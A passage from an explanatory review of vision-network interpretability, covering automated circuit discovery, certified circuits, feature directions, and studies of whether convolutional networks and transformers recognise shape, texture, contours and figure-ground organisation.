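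Bozoukov also traced a small circuit. Two seventh-layer features, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, feed an eighth-layer feature for animal faces, which feeds ninth-layer features for fluffy white fur and dog legs. The first step resembles the union over left- and right-facing dog heads that Olah's group found between single units, but it connects mixtures of units. The second step is harder to describe as building a whole from parts, since a face feature feeds a leg feature.

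The evidence for specialisation is uneven. The 5×5 branch holds about 40% of the face feature's total weight, measured as a length. But that branch has 64 of the layer's 512 units, so if the share is a ratio of ordinary vector lengths, a feature spread evenly over all units would have √(64/512), or about 35%, of its weight there. Bozoukov and Gorton both give examples, not a full catalogue.

Another option is to change the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a method that inserts extra layers whose channels each have a single meaning. The modified network performs about as well as the original. Its circuits are easier to read, but the original network may work differently.

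### From one photograph to many circuits

Tracing connections by hand takes too long for a large network, so several groups have automated it. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from a trained network and a single photograph. Their method returns a set of circuits, each of which is meant to represent one concept in the photograph. It works as follows:

1. Find the channels that respond to this photograph more strongly than to about 99% of the others in the dataset. Each becomes the starting point of a circuit.
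2. Set the starting channel to zero and measure how far each channel in the next layer falls. Ignore any that rise, and divide the falls by their total.
3. Compare the photographs that most excite the starting channel with those that most excite each later channel, and calculate the share that they have in common.
4. Keep the later channels that score high enough on both measures, and repeat from each of them until no more connections qualify.

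For example, if silencing a channel lowers three later channels by 6, 3 and 1, their sensitivity scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A statistical method for finding extreme values sets the threshold for this score. The threshold for the overlap of photographs is the average overlap across the later layer.

A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits in a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50), including one for the sky in the background, one for flags and one for a clock. To test whether the circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues set their channels to zero for 100 random ImageNet photographs. They then did the same with equal numbers of random channels and of channels from outside the circuits. The table gives the network's average output score, before its conversion into a probability:

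| Channels set to zero | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |
| Random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| In the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |

In all four networks, removing the circuits lowered the score far more than removing other channels did. This is partly expected, because the method starts from channels that are unusually active for the photograph, and many of the others are probably close to zero already. The test is also weak evidence on whether each circuit represents a single concept. To assess that, Kwon and colleagues asked 33 people, and more than 90% of them found the connections appropriate. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that one concept may be spread over several circuits and that some strong connections remain hard to interpret.

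The third step probably also biases the search against the kind of combination the usual explanation describes. The photographs with the strongest vertical edges needn't contain corners, so a vertical-edge channel and a corner channel may share few of their top photographs even if one feeds the other. The requirement favours connected channels that respond to roughly the same thing. One published circuit, for a peacock, begins with blue tones in general, continues with blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and ends with blue patterns on decorative objects. The concept becomes more specific at each stage, but nothing in the circuit shows parts being combined into an arrangement.

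### Circuits that survive a change of photographs

Many automatic methods for finding circuits start from a set of photographs of one category, and the circuit they find can change when someone swaps a few photographs for others that are just as good. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a procedure that works with any discovery method. The procedure runs the method 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the photographs made by deleting each one with a probability of 60%. It certifies a channel as part of the circuit if the method selects it almost every time, and as outside the circuit if the method almost never selects it. It abstains on all other channels and leaves them out of the circuit.

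The certificate is a mathematical guarantee. If p is the probability of deletion and τ the share of runs that must agree, then a certified decision stays the same after any r additions, removals or replacements of photographs, where r is the whole-number part of

log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r is 1. The main results for images guarantee stability against a change to one photograph, with 99.9% confidence. Guaranteeing stability against five changes at the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the photographs in each run, which can leave too few for the discovery method to work well. With larger sets of photographs, Anani and colleagues guaranteed stability against up to 59 changes.

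They also tested whether a circuit is sufficient, by setting all channels outside it to zero and measuring how often the remaining network named the right category. The circuits came from ImageNet photographs of 100 categories. ImageNet-A and OOD-CV are collections on which the full network does badly. Each accuracy is the best over all circuit sizes, with the share of channels kept in brackets:

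| Photographs | Full ResNet-101 | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70% kept) | 95% (34% kept) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40% kept) | 93% (27% kept) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40% kept) | 94% (34% kept) |

Removing two-thirds of a network's channels made it more accurate. Anani and colleagues attribute the gain to the loss of misleading or competing features. In the circuit for digital watches, for example, the procedure kept channels that respond to watch faces and abstained on many that respond to hands and wrists. But they tested each circuit only on photographs of its own category. A network that labelled every image "digital watch" would score 100% on photographs of digital watches, and removing evidence for other categories moves the network towards doing that. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the circuit recognises watches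 better than the full network does.

When Anani and colleagues searched for circuits again in the other collections, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary ones did. The exception was ImageNet-O, a further collection, where overlap varied widely for both kinds.

Stability doesn't make a channel's meaning any clearer. A channel like 4e:55 could belong to a cat circuit in all 1,000 runs and still respond to cars. The certified image circuits also include every connection between their channels, so they don't show which connections matter. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier circuits in vision models in general.

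Żukowska and colleagues' own method selects connections in vision transformers. It takes a photograph and a copy with the object painted out, then replaces the signal along one connection at a time with the signal from the copy. If the output hardly changes, it drops the connection. They call a circuit faithful if the network performs almost as well when restricted to it, and their faithful circuits were up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods. Selecting connections also allows a polysemantic component to belong to several circuits through different connections. But each component in their diagrams is an attention head or a whole block of units, which is too coarse to show how a network combines edge channels into corner detectors.

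### Combining directions instead of channels

The idea of combination doesn't require each feature to have its own channel. A feature can be a direction, a weighted mixture of channels, and Olah and colleagues already define circuits in a way that allows this. Let dₖ be the amount of channel k in an earlier direction and gⱼ the amount of unit j in a later one. The grid of weights between the two directions is

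G(u, v) = Σⱼ Σₖ gⱼ · wⱼₖ(u, v) · dₖ

If each direction consists of a single channel, the formula gives the ordinary grid between two channels. In the sketch, a later unit with weights of 1 on A and −1 on B has a connection of 1 to the left-facing dog, −1 to the right-facing dog and 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 to the car. The unit therefore ignores cars, which a reader could not tell from the two weights and the dog labels alone. When the later direction mixes several units, the formula is only approximate because it leaves out their ReLUs.

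*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives an example of how directions can combine. In a circuit for a tennis ball in CLIP, one fifth-layer feature responds to the edges on both sides of the ball and another to its lower edge. They lead to a sixth-layer feature for a round object, and later to one for a ball. This is close to the usual explanation, but like the curve circuit from that work, the circuit doesn't show where the edges have to lie.

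Choosing the directions is difficult. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit to, and they admit that this is slightly circular. In practice, the choice depends on the method used. The fifth-layer curves of InceptionV1, for example, can be described as ten units, a larger family of single directions or one group of directions. Fel and colleagues argue that the many separate curve features are an artefact of the autoencoder, which has to use a new feature for each small range of angles. They also suggest that units which respond to two opposite curves pick up the part of the shared representation that repeats every half turn. If the two curves that unit 359 responds to are opposites, the unit may not be a mixture of two features.

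Fel and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data they built from circles, spheres and other curved shapes, where the correct answer was known. Their grouped method recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. Because the data matched the grouped method's assumptions, the result shows that an autoencoder can break up a continuous feature, but not how often real networks contain such features.

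The choice of directions doesn't change what the next layer computes. If a later unit applies weights w to the channels at one position, their contribution is

w · x = w · b + Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · (x − x̂)

The left-hand side contains only the network's own weights and activations. The right-hand side splits the same number into contributions from features and an error term for what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A different set of directions splits it differently, so two methods can give different circuits for the same circle unit even though its response to every photograph is unchanged.

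## Whether shape detectors mean that the network recognises shape

InceptionV1 contains detectors for corners, curves, circles and boundaries. To recognise objects by their shape, the network would also need a layer that represents the outline of the whole object, including how its parts fit together, and its classification would have to depend on that outline. A network can have many local shape detectors without meeting either condition. For example, it could add up the evidence from pointed ears, whiskers and round eyes and classify the image as a cat when the total is high enough, wherever those parts are in the picture.

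In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues call the usual explanation the "shape hypothesis" and cite Zeiler and Fergus's pictures as support for it. But those pictures show parts of objects and give little evidence of how the network uses the arrangement of the parts.

### A classifier that ignores arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that work like the imaginary cat detector. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which don't widen the receptive field. In these "BagNets", each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes a score for every category from each patch and averages the scores over the image, so the positions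 of the patches don't affect the result. An image of five loose wheels would therefore give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle would.

BagNets were surprisingly accurate on ImageNet. With 17-pixel patches, their top five predictions included the correct category for 80.5% of photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, they reached 87.6%, compared with 83.5% for Zeiler and Fergus's network, although BagNets are deeper and more recent.

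BagNets may still use the shapes of small parts, such as beaks and fingers, because a 33-pixel patch is larger than the 27-pixel windows in which Zeiler and Fergus saw corners. The patches with the most evidence for flamingos showed their beaks, and those for book jackets showed text. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people hold up the fish for the camera. BagNets show that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without the outline of the whole object, so training on the labels alone does little to make it learn outlines.

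Brendel and Bethge tested whether VGG-16, an ordinary network, also ignores arrangement. They used images that kept the statistics of local features but scrambled the overall layout. The network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of these images very hard to recognise.

They also hid several separate patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. If hiding a wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 3 and hiding the saddle lowers it by 1, hiding both lowers it by 4 in a network that only adds up local evidence. Any other result means that the parts interact. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction, so the BagNet is a poorer model of them than of VGG-16.

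### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to measure which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. They first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain little or no texture, and the networks did much worse than people. However, such pictures look very different from the photographs in the training set, which could explain the failure. They therefore used style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks sorted these into 16 categories. The table gives the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

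| | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the architecture in which Olah's group found circle detectors built from curve detectors. The same architecture therefore followed the texture in more than two-thirds of these answers. Both findings can be true, because a circle detector can contribute to the score for a clock even if the network can sometimes recognise a clock without its outline.

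The texture preference also depends on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version, where ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The same architecture can therefore learn to use larger structures when small patches are not enough to identify the category.

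### Removing one cue at a time

The experiment shaped the debate for years, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what it measured. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they point out that the repainted images mix the cues. The borrowed "texture" often includes colours and pieces of contour, and it covers the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

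Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles counts as bottle texture even though each bottle has a shape. A network that detects small shapes but ignores their arrangement could rely on texture in this sense.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each 224-pixel image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 3×3 grid has tiles about 75 pixels wide and destroys the overall outline, while a 6×6 grid has tiles about 37 pixels wide and also breaks up many parts. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour they converted the image to greyscale. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each. The table gives accuracy as a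 percentage of accuracy on the original images:

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (modern convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

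Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that better training reduces this reliance. But by their measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a sample of photographs, while the 6×6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A larger drop in accuracy after shuffling could be partly due to this difference. Shuffling also adds false edges between tiles, and some modern training methods use similar distortions, which could help those networks on this test. But in a further test that weakened two cues at once, networks did better with only shape left than with only texture, which supports the conclusion.

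The 3×3 column is the most relevant to whole outlines. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the outline was broken into pieces, so it did not need a whole outline for most of these images. People kept 96.5%, which suggests that the task hardly required one. The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. In the same study, networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

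Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the scoring as well as the images. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape score, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are allowed. Across the convolutional networks they tested, average accuracy on the repainted images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture when all 1,000 categories were allowed, but 20% and 30% when the answers were limited to a preselected set. The shape score calculated from these averages is 16% with all categories and 40% with the preselected set.

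Their replacement benchmark tests shape and texture in separate pictures. The shape pictures cover ten categories, such as clocks, and the texture pictures cover ten others, such as strawberries. For each picture, the network scores 1 if it ranks the correct category first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the repainted images. The network can therefore use shape when a picture contains little else, but the test doesn't measure which cue it would follow in a photograph that contains both. The shapes also include distinctive local details, not just outlines.

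### The same pieces in two arrangements

A stricter test of arrangement uses two pictures made of the same pieces. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to generate sets of 16 square tiles that form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets a point only if it recognises both. With nine possible categories, guessing gets both right 1 time in 81, or about 1.2%.

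ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and the three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. The low BagNet scores show that the joins between neighbouring tiles aren't enough to find the answer. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with captions, scored 77.8%. The two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%, so accuracy at recognising objects in photographs is a poor predictor of this ability.

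Training on repainted photographs greatly increased the share of shape answers in the earlier experiment, but it had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can therefore stop relying on texture without getting better at recognising how parts fit together.

Doshi and colleagues also compared the activations that different pictures produce in each layer. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles produced more similar activations than two wolves made from different tiles, all the way to the last layer. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with captions, the two wolves were more similar. But the anagrams are generated paintings, and networks trained on broader collections of images may have had more training on that style, so the comparison doesn't prove that convolutional networks can't represent an arrangement.

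### Linking separate edges into a contour

In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (2025), three of the same researchers, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, tested what a convolutional network can learn to do with edges that are far apart. Contour integration is the ability to see a line of separate edge pieces as one contour. Many theories of human vision explain it by sideways connections between neighbouring cells or by feedback from later stages. A feedforward network such as AlexNet has neither, because its signals only travel from earlier layers to later ones.

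Each test image measured 512 by 512 pixels and contained 256 small striped patches, called Gabor elements. In half of the images, 12 of the elements lined up along a hidden path. Each of these images had a partner with the same elements in the same places, except that the 12 pointed in random directions. Only the alignment between neighbouring elements could distinguish the two images, because the elements' positions and density were the same in both and no single element gave a clue.

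The researchers trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer of AlexNet to see how much that layer reveals about the contour. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. No layer exceeded 60% with random weights, while the best layer reached 68% with weights trained on ImageNet. The researchers then fine-tuned the network, continuing to train all its weights on the new task with about 5,000 images. Accuracy rose to 94.3% in the best case. The gain depended on depth, since fine-tuning with the classifier attached to the second convolutional layer gave only 59.6%, compared with 91.5% when it was attached after the last pooling layer.

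The network could have relied only on nearby elements having similar orientations. To rule this out, the researchers moved the contour elements sideways, off the path, by up to 8 pixels. The elements were still close together and pointed in similar directions, but they no longer continued each other, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The researchers also used guided backpropagation to show that the fine-tuned network uses the elements along the path. The displacement test is better evidence because of the problems with guided backpropagation.

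### Why gradual growth matters

Neighbouring contour elements were about 32 pixels apart, and each was about 16 pixels long. A window must be roughly 48 pixels across to hold two elements and 368 pixels across to hold a straight row of 12. Receptive fields in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer are 195 pixels across, large enough for about six elements in a row. Earlier layers can respond to a pair or a short chain, and later layers can detect whether the chain continues.

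To test whether this growth matters, Doshi and colleagues built "PinholeNets", versions of AlexNet with the same number of layers and channels but much smaller receptive fields. They trained them on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on contours. The contour results below come from the fifth convolutional layer:

| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Contour accuracy (%) |
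|---|---|---|---|
| PinholeNet P11 | 11 | 45.6 | 52.3 |
| PinholeNet P17 | 17 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
| PinholeNet P31 | 31 | 54.5 | 61.8 |
| PinholeNet P33 | 33 | 53.9 | 70.7 |
| AlexNet, half the training | 195 | 50.2 | 89.3 |
| AlexNet | 195 | about 56 | 88.8 |

The smallest PinholeNet classified objects nearly as well as AlexNet but could hardly detect contours. The half-trained AlexNet classified objects less accurately than two of the PinholeNets but detected contours far better. The ability to classify objects is evidently separate from the ability to link edges.

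A large receptive field at the end of the network does not make up for small ones in earlier layers. Every unit in the second fully connected layer can draw on the whole image, but the two smallest PinholeNets still failed there. P31 and P33 did better, and AlexNet did best. This fits the usual explanation well, since a long contour seems to require intermediate layers that first link neighbouring pieces. However, the PinholeNets also lack max pooling and use different filter sizes and strides, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of receptive field size. P33 beat P31 by 9 percentage points with receptive fields only 2 pixels wider, so details other than width probably matter too.

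Nobody examined the weights of the fine-tuned network. The experiment shows that stacked convolutions can link edges over long distances, but not which units link them or whether those units use short contours as parts of longer ones. The linear classifier may also contribute by adding up evidence from several places.

### A bias towards gentle curves

The researchers then compared the network with people. In each trial, a participant saw an image with a contour and a paired image without one, each for half a second, and said which had the contour. The analysis covered 78 people and 1,000 pairs of images. The angle between successive contour elements ranged from 15 degrees, a gentle bend, to 75 degrees, a jagged path. People detected gentle contours well and did worse as the angle increased.

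The researchers measured how much more strongly the network's "contour" output responded to the image with the contour than to the other image in the pair. If the same pairs are easy for the network and for people, this difference should be larger for the pairs that more people got right. For a network fine-tuned on a wide range of angles, the correlation between this difference and human accuracy was only 0.19. This network detected jagged contours better than people did and didn't show the decline that people showed.

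They next fine-tuned 16 networks, each on a single angle between 0 and 30 degrees. The correlation with people peaked at 20 degrees, where it reached 0.77, although they had expected straight lines to give the best match. The highest value one could expect was about 0.79, because people don't agree perfectly with each other. Networks fine-tuned on 60 or 75 degrees had negative correlations, which means that they tended to do better where people did worse.

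None of these networks trained on human answers, although the researchers did use the human data to choose the best of 16 angles. The peak stayed near 20 degrees when they attached the classifier to other layers, so it is unlikely to be specific to one layer. Neighbouring edges in natural scenes also often differ by about 20 degrees, which could explain why human vision has such a bias. The match is strong evidence that a feedforward network can reproduce which contours people find difficult, but Doshi and colleagues make clear that it isn't evidence that people learn the task this way. They suggest that sideways connections and feedback may strengthen the signals from likely contour elements before later stages link them.

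Training on labels alone did not produce this ability. Without fine-tuning, ResNet-50 reached about 69% on contours and a vision transformer only 58%, even though a transformer's attention can connect distant patches directly. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) puts more weight on large-scale data and a bias towards contour integration than on architecture. However, the PinholeNet results for AlexNet show that some designs can prevent a network from having this ability.

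### Figure and ground

To represent an object's outline, a network also has to work out which side of a boundary belongs to the object. A short piece of the boundary often isn't enough to tell, because the same edge could belong to an object on either side. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports tests of 25 transformers. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, to label patches of ordinary photographs as figure (the main object) or ground (everything else). They then applied the probes, without further training, to images in which they controlled the cues.

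One set of images kept the outlines from the photographs but filled the object and the background with random textures or colours. Probes for several transformers lost no accuracy on these images, so they can't have depended on the original textures. On other sets, which used artificial shapes, most probes tended to label a region as figure if the other region surrounded it or if its border bulged outwards. The evidence for an effect of parallel borders was weaker, and symmetry had no clear effect. Probes for transformers with random weights did much worse on the photographs, so the ability to tell figure from background comes from training.

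Probes of early layers did fairly well on ordinary photographs but stayed around chance on the images with controlled cues, probably because the probes had picked up features that merely tend to accompany objects in photographs. Information about figure and ground was usually strongest in the middle layers. In a transformer, limited receptive fields can't explain why it doesn't peak earlier.

These results show that networks can represent more about an object's outline than the texture experiments suggest. But a probe only shows that a layer contains the information, and the study did not test whether the network uses it to classify the object. Training also made a difference. Most of the transformers trained on object labels lost substantial accuracy when the textures changed, but DeiT III lost much less. A network trained on labels can therefore learn to separate figure from ground by shape,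 but does not always do so.
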